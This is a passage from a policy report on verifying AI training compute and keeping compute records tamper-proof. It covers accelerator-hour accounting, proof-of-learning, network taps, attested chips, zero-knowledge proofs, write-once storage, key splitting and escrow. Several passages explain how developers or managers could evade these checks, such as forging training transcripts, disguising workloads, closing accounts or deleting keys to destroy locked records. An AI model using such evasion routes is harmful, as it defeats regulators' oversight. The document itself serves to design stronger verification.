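The accounts of one data centre can also balance while the provider does not disclose another. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study that the Joint Research Centre published, suggests that regulators keep a map of large clusters. They could draw on company announcements, chip vendors' reports of large sales and, for suspected serious offenders, satellite images and energy data. The revoked US order on AI had asked for reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. That limit was too high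 for this purpose, because the 10,000 accelerators in the earlier example reach only a tenth of it but could pass the EU threshold in 29 days.

### From hours to operations

The hours show how long a customer had the chips, but the customer may have done more with them than it declared. The verifier therefore has to estimate how many hours the declared work should have taken. This is difficult because a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

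One solution is to assume that the customer worked efficiently:

accelerator-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The 90-day run in the earlier example was billed for 21.6 million accelerator-hours. If the developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the verifier assumes 50% utilisation, the declaration accounts for only 5 million of those hours, which is a good reason to investigate. But if the developer truthfully declares 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the same calculation accounts for about 17 million hours. The developer would seem to have hidden the remaining fifth, more than 4 million hours, just because its chips ran at 40% of their peak instead of 50%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier could help the developer reach the assumed efficiency, which a rival government might be reluctant to do.

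Power readings offer another way to estimate how many operations the chips did. The verifier multiplies the energy that the chips used by the number of operations they can do per unit of energy. That number changes with the type of arithmetic, the cooling and the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, its chips' speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Chips also often repeat calculations during training because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations in which the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. A verifier that didn't know about the repetition would suspect that a third of the work was secret.

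A verifier can also run the declared workload on similar hardware, record how power draw and network traffic change over time, and look for the same pattern in the provider's telemetry. But an operator can disguise one workload as another, so a matching pattern isn't proof. The provider also has to account for scientific simulations on the same chips. It could move them to other hardware or, if they aren't sensitive, show the verifier the code.

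In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated compute accounting as moderately feasible, requiring less than a year of work. That seems fair for a rough balance of hours, but converting power to operations still needs research.

### Comparing the developer with its provider

Under the EU's rules, the verifier can start with existing documents. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates described earlier, one based on the hardware and one on the model. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer had broken the rules, and they note that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two.

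A factor of ten is too lenient as a trigger for questions, because the false declaration in the example would avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties with a gap of only 3.5. The regulator would do better to ask for an explanation at a factor of two and reserve accusations for larger gaps or contradictions with other documents.

A dishonest developer can make its two estimates agree, since it writes both. The regulator could derive a third estimate from the energy consumption that the developer must document, but the developer supplies that figure too. The compute provider's records are better evidence, unless the developer and the provider are the same company or closely tied.

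About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so an EU regulator would often need another government's help to get these records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their providers to confirm the figures. A developer with something to hide won't ask, but a regulator can at least notice which developers refuse.

Test scores are a weaker check. Larger training runs tend to produce better models, so a very high score from a supposedly small run is worth questioning, though the developer may have found a more efficient method.

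### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit's 2023 design gets evidence from the chips. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory to the provider's storage. The firmware would keep a hash of the copy on the chip, or sign the hash and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. For each copy, the developer would have to present the training transcript (the settings, data and checkpoints described earlier) of a run that leads to those weights.

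Governments would also track every chip from the factory to its owner and keep a directory of owners. The verifier could then pick chips at random. An inspector would check each chip's serial number, collect its hashes and look for signs of physical tampering.

The verifier needs to inspect only a few chips to catch a large run. Suppose a provider owns 100,000 chips and used 10,000 of them for the 90-day run. A randomly chosen chip has a 10% chance of having taken part. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that took part has a 95% chance of having saved at least one in the last 30 days, after the run had crossed the EU threshold. Each inspection therefore has a 9.5% chance of finding evidence, and 24 inspections have a 91% chance of finding it at least once.

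Catching smaller training runs takes more inspections, as does monitoring a larger stock of chips. Shavit estimated that in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, about 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching any run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

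Shavit's design requires features that many existing chips lack. The firmware needs the weights' location in memory and can't easily distinguish training from other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the required technology was not yet available.

### Repeating parts of a training run

A transcript is useful only if the verifier can tell a genuine one from a forgery. The best-known test, proof-of-learning, dates from 2021. The verifier checks that the initial weights look random, chooses pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. It accepts a pair if

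‖W′ − W‖ < ε

where W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's own result, and ‖W′ − W‖ is the distance between them. The tolerance ε allows for small variations in the hardware. If ε is too small, honest developers will fail the test, and if it is too large, forgers have room to work in.

Proof-of-learning was designed to settle disputes over who owned a model, against a thief who had the finished weights but hadn't trained the model. A developer hiding a forbidden training run is harder to catch, because it knows the model's true history and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost on a convincing false one.

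The test has weaknesses even against the thief. *SEDULity* (2025), a proposal for using model training to secure a blockchain, reports that one group produced a valid-looking proof with much less work than honest training takes. Another group concluded that a robust test wouldn't be possible until researchers understood deep learning better. *OVIG* (2026), a more recent proposal for checking training, cites a 2023 paper titled *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*.

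Verifiers can cheat too. An auditor paid a fixed fee per check could skip the heavy computation and report that everything was fine. One method that *SEDULity* reviews includes a "capture-the-flag" protocol to deter lazy verifiers.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* proposed a stronger version, proof-of-training-data, in 2023. The developer commits in advance to a random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data, so it can't choose either one to support a false account of the training. The verifier also tests a checkpoint on the data declared for the last hour of training. A model briefly fits its most recent data unusually well, so if the checkpoint does no better on that data than on other text, the developer probably trained it on something else. In the paper's experiments, these tests caught every attack known from the proof-of-learning literature.

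*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the tests powerful but notes that researchers have tried them only in limited experiments and nobody has proved they would withstand new attacks. A random data order is also impossible when a model generates its own data as it trains, so the verifier would have to check how the model generated that data.

Random checks are also unlikely to catch a transcript that is false in only one or two places. If one of the 2,160 hours in the example run is false, twelve random checks have a 0.6% chance of finding it. A test that takes little compute and covers every segment would help more than a few extra compute-heavy checks. *Training Witnesses* (September 2026) takes this approach by tying a compact geometric summary of the weights to a continuous record of the training, so that a cheat can't break the record in only a few places without detection.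 The paper contains a security argument and describes the method as fast and light on compute. Proof-of-learning also looked convincing at first, so outsiders should try to break the new method before a regulator relies on it.

### Recording traffic as it passes

All of these tests start from the developer's own account of the run. MIRI's 2026 working paper proposes collecting evidence separately by placing network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, on the links into and out of a group of AI servers. If a provider runs a job and leaves it out of its log, the taps will still have recorded the job's traffic.

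For a single request to a chatbot, the process would be:

1. The request enters the servers and the answer leaves over a link with a tap. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of data packets, without interpreting their contents.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. The provider sees the same signal and recalculates the hashes, which lets it confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
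3. The provider stores the plaintext, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it, and writes a list that says which hashes belong to which request.
4. Weeks or years later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random.
5. The provider puts the matching plaintext into a closed computing environment inside its own data centre, with no connection to outside networks.
6. At least three separate computer systems, which the provider, the verifier and a third party each trust, check the plaintext against the hashes and run the model again. They also check whether the request broke any agreed rule.
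7. If the systems agree, they release a short result. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room.

The verifier can use ordinary AI chips for step 6 even if it doesn't trust them. A small, simple computer sends the chip the request but not the answer the provider recorded, so a compromised chip can't copy that answer. The computer itself then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one.

If the provider doesn't produce plaintext with the right hash, it fails the check outright. If the repeated answer differs from the recorded one, the record could be false or there could have been a technical fault, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on how to investigate.

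Taps suit deployment better than training. A model may need only a few hundred accelerators to answer requests, and these can exchange data freely inside one monitored boundary. A training run may use the whole cluster, so either the boundary has to surround all of it or the taps have to handle the far larger flow of data between chips. The design also depends on no data bypassing the taps, so it needs cameras or guards, random inspections, and measures against hidden signals sent by radio or over the power lines.

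MIRI presents the paper as a working draft and invites experts to find its mistakes. Companies already sell network taps, and stock exchanges use them, but nobody has tested the whole system against a determined opponent. The draft's target is a cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For $400 million of servers, that would be less than $40 million, or less than $4 million for the ideal. The target is a judgement about what companies and governments would accept, and the actual cost could be higher.

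### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction p of the records is false, and the verifier picks one at random. The chance that it picks a true record, and so finds nothing, is 1 − p. If it picks n records independently, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of records are false, the chance that 3,000 random checks find at least one false record is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The formula doesn't include the size of the archive, so at the same false rate, 3,000 checks are as effective for a trillion records as for a million.

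| Checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Over 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3 ÷ p checks.

Random checks can still miss many false records. At a billion requests a day, a false rate of 0.1% means a million false records, and a provider whose rate is well below 0.1% will probably escape detection. If somebody used one of those billion requests to plan an attack, 3,000 random checks would have only a 0.0003% chance of finding it, so investigators need to search for it directly, by account or time.

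The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a false record. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of detection with 3,000 checks falls from 95% to 78%, and the verifier needs about 6,000 checks to get back to 95%.

False alarms are just as important. If faulty hardware or software makes one honest record in a thousand fail, then 3,000 checks of an honest provider will produce three failures on average, and at least one 95% of the time. A provider that falsified 0.1% of its records would produce much the same result. Before the checks begin, both sides therefore need to measure how often honest records fail.

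Thousands of checks are affordable if each repeats a single request, but not if each repeats an hour of training. The example run lasts only 2,160 hours, and repeating all of them would cost as much as the run itself. Repeating 3,000 one-minute segments would cost only about $1.2 million, but the developer would have to save the full training state every minute. If each save stopped the chips for five seconds, the lost time would cost another $4.2 million, or 8% of the rent. Storage would be an additional cost.

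### Getting the same answer twice

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps four digits starts with 1,000 and adds 0.4 three times, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the three small numbers first, it gets 1.2, and the total becomes 1,001. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order depends on how the software divides the work. A tiny difference can lead a language model to choose another word, after which the rest of its answer may differ.

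MIRI argues that a verifier can still reproduce an answer exactly if the developer records five things:

- the chip model
- the exact weights, in the compressed form that the developer deployed
- how the developer split the model across chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size, which is the number of requests that the chips processed together at each step.

Only the batch size, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment. The developer also has to avoid calculations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The verifier can then imitate the original order of additions, even on a different type of hardware. MIRI's researcher has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, though the software is a proof of concept and not yet efficient. Anyone who keeps a deployment log should add these five items now, because without them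 a later verifier may be unable to reproduce the answers.

Alternatively, statistical tests can check whether the declared model could plausibly have produced the recorded answer, while tolerating small differences. They are easier to run, but they can miss cheating that stays within that tolerance.

### Attested hardware

With attestation, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about the software it is running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes extending this to entire workloads. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would sign a receipt for every piece of work. If three chips contributed 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ operations to a model, the second processors could combine their receipts into a single statement that training took less than 10²⁵ operations, without revealing the exact total. Forcing the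 enclosure open would erase the signing key.

Simpler forms of attestation are already on sale as part of "confidential computing", which encrypts data while a chip is processing it. In April 2025 the versions for AI chips didn't yet cover jobs that ran on several chips at once, although Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would. The full device with its enclosure was then still a design, and its overhead hadn't been measured. Early versions would need occasional physical inspections.

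The provider holds the chips for years, which gives it plenty of time to attack them. A verifier must also trust the manufacturer. A national regulator checking a domestic company may accept that, but rival governments will probably not trust each other's suppliers. MIRI strongly advises against trying to build complex chips that both sides would trust. Arms-control researchers have worked on the same problem for nuclear inspections for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple electronics.

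### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. The verifier checks the proof mathematically, so it doesn't need a trusted chip or a closed room. The difficulty is that creating the proof takes a lot of computation.

MIRI cites measurements for two proof systems. ZKML took about an hour on 128 processor cores and used a terabyte of memory to produce a proof for a model with 81 million parameters. The zkLLM system, designed for language models, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 accelerator to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 2,048 tokens. Running that model on the same text without producing a proof takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, which an H100 can do in a fraction of a second.

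Random sampling makes this overhead more manageable. One A100 can produce about 108 such proofs a day, so 3,000 proofs a day would occupy 28 A100s. MIRI calculates that 100 accelerators in a fleet of 200,000 could produce 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

MIRI expects each proof to cost about ten times as much for a model a hundred times larger. That estimate extends a trend far beyond the largest model in those measurements. These proofs also use whole numbers, whereas AI chips use rounded fractions, so the proven answer may differ slightly from the one the customer received. No one has yet found a way to replay the chip's calculation exactly inside a zero-knowledge proof. Proofs of training are harder still, and Shavit judged in 2023 that they couldn't yet scale to the most advanced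 models.

### What employees know

A large AI project involves hundreds of people, and some of them will know if the records are false. An engineer who worked on a three-month training run will notice if the records show it took one month. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that verifiers interview employees and ask them to check the declarations about their own work. It also proposes that the company send many employees to the verifier's office for visits of equal length, so that managers can't tell who reported a problem.

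Staff can report false records without any new technology. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. But a company can limit what each employee knows or choose a small, loyal team, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that the records are true.

### Preparing records for later checks

Providers and developers can prepare for most of these methods before they are mature, and should start early because nobody can later recreate a batch size or power reading that wasn't recorded.

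| Method | Maturity | What to do now |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up accelerator-hours | Usable with existing records | Give the verifier a monthly balance for every site, including idle and broken machines |
| Comparing hours with operations | Rough estimates only | Keep raw power readings and the utilisation that each large job achieved |
| Snapshots by chip firmware | Design | Keep serial numbers and a record of every chip's owner and location |
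| Repeating parts of training | Works in experiments, but not proven against new forgeries | Commit to the seed and data order in advance, and keep randomly chosen pairs of checkpoints |
| Network taps | Untested as a complete system | Try one on a small cluster |
| Exact replay of answers | Demonstrated on a small model | Log the five items that a replay needs |
| Attested hardware | Simple versions on sale, full version a design | Switch on existing features and store the signed statements |
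| Zero-knowledge proofs | Measured on models of up to 13 billion parameters | Keep the deployed weights, so that someone can produce a proof later |
| Reports from employees | Usable | Give staff a confidential contact outside the company |

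## Keeping copies outside the provider's control

A hash held by an outsider can prove that a record has disappeared, but recovering the record requires another copy. Keeping that copy in a second building protects it from a fire, but not from a manager who can delete both copies. To protect against management, a different company must hold the copy under a contract that the provider cannot cancel on its own. The provider can send bills and telemetry to such a company in encrypted form at little cost or risk. Checkpoints are harder because they contain the model itself, and there is a serious argument for never letting them leave the data centre.

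### Three meanings of "offsite"

People call a copy offsite when it is in another building, controlled by another administrator (a person or program that can delete files), or held by another legal owner. Two buildings often share one administrator, so a single command or software fault can erase the copies in both. A second administrator solves that problem, but if both work for the provider, the same managers can order both to delete their copies.

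| Failure | Another building | Another administrator | Another legal owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental loss | Helps after a fire or flood, but not after a mistaken deletion that spreads to both sites | Helps after mistakes and software faults | Helps, even if the provider closes down |
| Deliberate destruction | Little help | Stops one employee, intruder or AI agent, but not management | Stops management too |
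| Later alteration | No help if the second site copies every change | Preserves the original unless management orders otherwise | Preserves the original |
| False entry | No help | No help | No help |
| Omission | No help | No help | Can reveal a missing delivery, but not a job left out of one |

Each column assumes that the copy really has that kind of separation, but it may not. For example, an escrow agent (a neutral company that holds something for two other parties) might rent its storage from the compute provider whose records it keeps. The copy would formally have another owner, but the provider's staff could still wipe the disks.

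### The fire in Daejeon

In late September 2025, a fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre that runs systems for the South Korean government. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* reports that the fire affected 647 systems and destroyed 96. One of those destroyed was G-Drive, a shared drive where officials kept 858 terabytes of work files. The government concluded that the drive would be difficult to recover because nobody had made a backup, according to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*.

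Reports differ on how many people lost files. Lee (2025), in *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*, puts the number at about 750,000 officials, while Government Technology reports that 125,000 used the drive. The larger figure may include everyone entitled to an account.

TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that the other 95 destroyed systems had backups. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that none of the 96 had server disaster recovery, which means a standby server that takes over at once. The two reports are consistent because a backup can be just a copy of the data. Services without a standby server stop until someone rebuilds them. An archive of compute records can tolerate a few weeks of downtime, so a provider with a limited budget should buy a second copy of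 the records before a standby server.

The reported excuse for having no backup was that G-Drive held too much data. At the archive price used earlier for checkpoints, storing a copy of its 858 terabytes would cost about $850 a month. A government may have good reasons not to use a commercial archive, but even several times that price would have been small for a system this important.

### UniSuper's private cloud

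UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost a large part of its computer systems in May 2024 because of a mistake at Google. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) reports that the software deleted one of the fund's "private clouds", which are groups of servers reserved for one customer, and not its whole account, as news coverage often says. Google's staff had left a field blank when they set up the private cloud with an internal tool in early 2023, so the software scheduled it for automatic deletion after a default term of one year. UniSuper got no warning because Google sends notices only when a customer asks for a deletion.

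In a joint statement with Google on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) said that it had kept duplicates in two geographies, that the deletion had removed both, and that backups "with an additional service provider" had limited the data loss. Google later said instead that the private cloud was in two zones of a single region, and credited backups in its own storage service and another company's backup software. iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024) reports that the fund did use other cloud companies, including for data records, so both kinds of backup may have helped.

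The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) claims that, without an outside backup, the fund, UniSuper, would have lost everything it stored with Google. That is hard to reconcile with Google's report that its own storage service still had the backups. Google has an interest in that account, but UniSuper's website now refers readers to it for clarification.

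Under either explanation, a single instruction covered all the duplicates but not the backups, so the duplicates failed and the backups survived. Backups in Google's storage would have been little use if Google had shut the whole account. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that in May 2026 Google blocked the account of Railway, a company that sells cloud infrastructure, and took it offline.

### Write-once storage, step by step

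AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* documents how write-once storage works in Amazon's storage service. Suppose a compute provider stores its telemetry for June 2027 there:

1. The provider creates a "bucket", a container for files, and turns on versioning and Object Lock. With versioning, a new file of the same name does not replace the old one.
2. It sets a default lock of five years for everything in the bucket.
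3. It uploads the June file on 1 July 2027. The service adds five years to the upload time and stores 1 July 2032 as the date until which this version is locked.
4. An employee uploads an edited file under the same name. The service accepts it as a new version and keeps the old one locked.
5. The employee tries to delete the original version permanently, and the service refuses. An ordinary delete command appears to succeed, but it only adds a marker that hides the file. An investigator should therefore ask for a list of all versions.

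The strength of the lock depends on its mode:

| Protection | Who can extend it | Who can shorten or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | Anyone with permission to set locks | Anyone with a special bypass permission |
| Compliance mode | Anyone with permission to set locks | Nobody in the account, including its most powerful user |
| Legal hold (no end date) | Not applicable | Anyone with permission to place holds |

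Governance mode is useful for testing but is weak protection for evidence. AWS's web console sends the bypass instruction by default, so an administrator with permission to bypass the lock can delete a locked file as easily as any other. A legal hold also offers limited protection, because the person who places it can usually lift it. When an investigation begins, the provider should extend the compliance lock as well as place a hold.

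A lock set on a single file overrides the bucket's five-year default, so a script could upload June's telemetry with a lock of one day. The provider can prevent this by setting a minimum lock period in the bucket's access policy, and an outsider should check that it has.

The service can also start the retention period later, which would suit a rule like the one in New York's original bill, where the period depended on when a model's deployment ended. With what AWS calls an event hold, the file stays locked while the model is in use, and the five years begin when someone releases the hold.

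### Closing the account

The only way to delete records early in compliance mode is to delete the whole account. The root user, who has the most power over an account, can close a standalone one with a few clicks. If the account belongs to a larger group, the group's central administrators can close it from their own console. AWS deletes the content 90 days after the account is closed. Until then, the customer can reopen the account, but only if it pays any outstanding balance within 30 days of closing it, which a bankrupt provider may be unable to do.

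A dishonest manager could therefore destroy a ten-year archive in about three months. To prevent this, the outside custodian should own the account, hold the root login, and pay the bill from money that the provider deposited in advance. If the provider has to own the account, the custodian should open a randomly chosen file at least once a month, so that it notices a closure in time to act.

The lock also restrains only AWS's customers. If Amazon stores its own compute records in the same service, its engineers maintain the lock software, set the clocks and have access to the disks. The same is true of any cloud company that archives its records on its own cloud. Such a company would do better to use a competitor's storage and encrypt the files first, so that the competitor can't see who rented accelerators, how many, and at what price.

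### Destroying and splitting the key

Encryption creates a second way to destroy a record, because nobody can read an encrypted file without its key, which is typically 32 bytes long. Write-once storage may preserve the encrypted June telemetry until 2032, but the telemetry is unreadable if a manager destroys the only key. AWS's key-management service makes customers wait only 7 to 30 days before it deletes a key, so someone who can't alter or delete a file under a five-year lock can make it useless in as little as a week.

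The provider can guard against this by splitting the key among several holders, so that some of them together can recover it and fewer learn nothing. The usual method comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who published it in 1979. For two out of three holders it uses a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 42:

1. The provider picks a random slope, say 17, which gives the line f(x) = 42 + 17x.
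2. It gives each holder one point on the line. The first gets f(1) = 59, the second f(2) = 76 and the third f(3) = 93.
3. It erases the slope and its own copy of the key.

Later the first and third holders meet. Their values differ by 34 over two steps, so the slope is 17, and going back one step from 59 gives 42. The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 59, and for every possible key there is a line that does. (Real systems use much larger numbers, which wrap around at a prime number so that the size of a share gives nothing away.)

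To require k holders out of n, the provider uses a curve with more random terms:

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

The record's encryption key is split into n shares, each kept by a different holder. Any k shares are enough to reconstruct the key, but k − 1 shares give no information about it. The record becomes unreadable only if at least n − k + 1 holders lose or destroy their shares.

| Split | Holders needed to read the record | Holders who must fail before it is lost |
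|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

A sensible default is to split the key into five shares, any three of which can open the archive. The holders could be the regulator, the escrow agent, a university, a law firm and a customers' association. The provider should not hold a share, and no country should be home to three of the holders, because its courts could then order them to open the archive or destroy their shares.

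The provider should log a hash of each share, so that a holder can't later hand in a false one unnoticed. It should also use a separate key for each customer and month, because holders who reassemble a key can read everything encrypted with it. Both precautions take almost no effort. Splitting protects only the key, so the encrypted files still need more than one copy. Someone also has to decrypt samples of these files, because the custodian can't tell whether an encrypted file contains telemetry or random noise.

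### Rule 17a-4 as a working model

Securities brokers in the United States have kept electronic records under similar conditions since 1997. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote its Rule 17a-4(f) with optical disks in mind and loosened it in 2022. FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022), a chart from the brokers' self-regulatory body, compares the two versions. Firms had to comply with the new version by May 2023.

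| Subject | Before the amendments | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Write-once only | Write-once, or a complete audit trail |
| Second copy | A duplicate, stored separately | A backup system, or other redundancy at least as good |
| Access for regulators | An independent third party promises to provide it | A third party or one of the firm's executives promises to provide it |
| File formats and source code | The firm could place them in escrow instead of supplying access information itself | The firm must supply the information needed to find and open records |
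| Cloud companies | Had to promise to hand over the records | Can promise to help, and not to obstruct, if the broker has its own access |

The audit trail must include every change and deletion, its date and time and, where a person made it, who that was. It must also let the firm re-create the original record. Brokers had complained that they maintained write-once systems only to satisfy the rule. The SEC agreed in the Federal Register (2022) that its staff normally ask for records from a firm's everyday systems, which are easier to search. Staff ask for the write-once copy when they suspect that someone has altered a record. For a compute provider, this suggests keeping the write-once copy in a cheap, slow archive and answering routine questions from a live database.

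Some brokers wanted a looser rule that would require only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted examiners to be able to test whether a firm can produce the original of a changed or deleted record. This is a good standard for compute providers too. A regulator could pick a billing line, ask the provider to change it in a test copy, and then demand the original.

The rule also covers the collapse of a firm. A broker that stops trading must keep its records for the rest of their retention periods, according to the current text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A cloud company that files the newer promise must also agree not to obstruct a trustee who is winding up the broker. If a failed broker no longer has enough staff to answer requests, SEC staff can use the broker's equipment or call on the executive or third party who signed the promise.

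The amendments weakened one protection that matters for compute records. A broker can now comply using its own audit trail, backup and executive, without an outsider holding anything. The SEC had proposed to drop the third party altogether after firms objected that outside access exposed them to leaks and cyberattacks, but it kept the option partly because others objected to losing it. One of them, NCC Group, argued that a broker has more reason to cooperate when someone else can produce the records anyway. That argument applies even more strongly to AI developers with their own data centres, because they have no customers or trading partners with matching records.

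Two other details need changing. The audit trail covers only final records, so a broker need not preserve each version of a daily list that it updates until the evening. A compute scheme should also cover the day's corrections, through frequent commitments to outside witnesses. The old option of placing file formats and source code in escrow is also worth reviving, because a checkpoint, unlike an invoice, may be useless five years later without the developer's software.

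Even a strict archive contains only what people put into it. In December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million because employees had discussed business in text and WhatsApp messages that the firm never preserved.

### Four custody arrangements

A regulator that wants more than the provider's own archive has four main options.

| Arrangement | Can someone restore a record that management destroys? | Risk of stolen weights | Foreign orders | Provider's insolvency | Cost |
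|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes with the regulator, plaintext on site | No | No added risk | A foreign court gets only hashes | Records may vanish with the company | Almost nothing |
| Encrypted copies with an escrow agent | Yes, if enough key holders cooperate | Low while the key stays split | Weak if holders are in several countries | Copies survive if someone has prepaid | Storage, plus fees for the agent and key holders |
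| Copies with a second provider | Only if the first provider can't cancel the contract | High, unless encrypted | Depends on the second provider's home country | Copies last until the payments stop | About $29,000 for the example run |
| Full copies with the state | Yes | High, with one very attractive target | The state controls access | Copies survive | Taxpayers bear most of it |

The second and third arrangements can use the same kind of storage, since an escrow agent may rent space from another cloud company. They differ in who controls the copies. A storage company follows its customer's instructions, so if the customer is the compute provider, the provider's managers can have the copies deleted. An escrow agent should have a contract with both the compute provider and the regulator. The contract should entitle the provider to a duplicate on request but never to the return of the only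 outside copy. It should also list the events that allow the agent to release records, such as insolvency, a court order or an unanswered request from the regulator.

The main danger of any outside copy is that someone could steal the model's weights. A thief who reaches the twelve pairs of checkpoints from the example run needs only one set of weights, which is 2 terabytes and takes 27 minutes to copy at ten gigabits a second. If the random draw selected an hour near the end of training, the thief gets an almost finished model without paying the $51 million for the run. Leaked bills and power readings would be far less dangerous. They would embarrass customers and help competitors, but nobody could run a model from them.

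A copy stored abroad may be the only one to survive if the provider's own government wants the evidence destroyed, but it may also be subject to foreign legal demands. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American cloud companies must comply with valid demands for data they control, even when they store it abroad. A European provider that puts unencrypted copies with an American company therefore gives US authorities a possible way to obtain them. If the copies are encrypted and the key holders are in several countries, a single court can obtain only unreadable files.

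Keeping full copies with the state solves the problem of insolvency, but it gives one authority a large store of private data and trade secrets, which it might use for industrial policy or surveillance. The state can also lose the records, as G-Drive showed. Of the four options, encrypted copies with an escrow agent offer the best balance for most records under a domestic regulator.

### The case for keeping everything on site

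MIRI's proposed system rules out escrow. The verifier receives only hashes, and confidential data never leaves the facility, "not even in encrypted form". MIRI assumes the hardest case, an agreement between rival states in which the verifier's government and companies together want to steal the other side's weights, code and training data. A verification system should not make that theft any easier.

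Keeping an encrypted copy offsite makes the data easier to steal. An intelligence service that copies the file can keep it for decades while it bribes key holders, looks for flaws in the encryption software or waits for better methods of breaking codes. The owner can't recall a stolen file or change its key. If the plaintext stays in a guarded building, a thief has to get inside and bring the data out unnoticed.

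But a hash can't restore a lost record. If the South Korean government had deposited a hash of every G-Drive file with an outsider, officials with old copies on their own computers could have shown that those copies were genuine, but files with no surviving copy would still have been lost.

Outside copies matter most when the operator destroys a record on purpose. MIRI relies on a model of deterrence in which a party won't cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. But an operator under investigation will prefer to destroy a record if the penalty for a missing record is smaller than the penalty for the violation it would reveal. It could blame a fire in the archive, so an operator that can't account for a loss should face the same consequences as for a proven violation.

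A second copy can give some protection even if the operator doesn't give the data to anyone else. The operator could keep the copy in another of its guarded data centres, in a locked room that needs two keys to open, one held by the operator and one by the verifier. A fire would then destroy only one copy, and the operator's managers couldn't quietly remove the other. They could still break down the door, but the verifier would know at once, without waiting for a hash check to fail. A government that was ready to abandon the agreement openly could seize both copies.

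The right arrangement therefore depends on the record and on who is checking it:

| Record | Domestic regulator | Rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Regulator and witnesses | Both governments and a third party |
| Bills, customer identities, restart logs, telemetry | Encrypted copy with an escrow agent, key split three out of five | Second guarded site with two locks |
| Selected checkpoints | The same, with a separate key for each pair | Second guarded site with two locks |
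| Request text | No outside copy | No outside copy |

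## Limiting what the records reveal

Some records in the schedule could do much more harm than others if they were leaked or misused. A provider's monthly total of accelerator-hours reveals almost nothing about any person, while a month of chatbot conversations can contain diagnoses, legal strategies and source code. A scheme can limit the harm by sharing totals, sealing telemetry and training data until a verifier needs them, and storing as few conversations as possible. Courts in the EU and the United States would probably accept a duty on companies to report computing totals, but a general duty to keep records of everybody's chats would be much easier to challenge.

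### What each record could expose

| Record, from least to most sensitive | What it could expose | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for a whole site | How busy the provider is | Competitors, investors |
| Customer identities and their hours | Who is preparing a large model; names of owners and staff | Competitors, share traders, foreign governments |
| Telemetry | The type of model, how often training crashed, how efficiently it ran | Rival developers |
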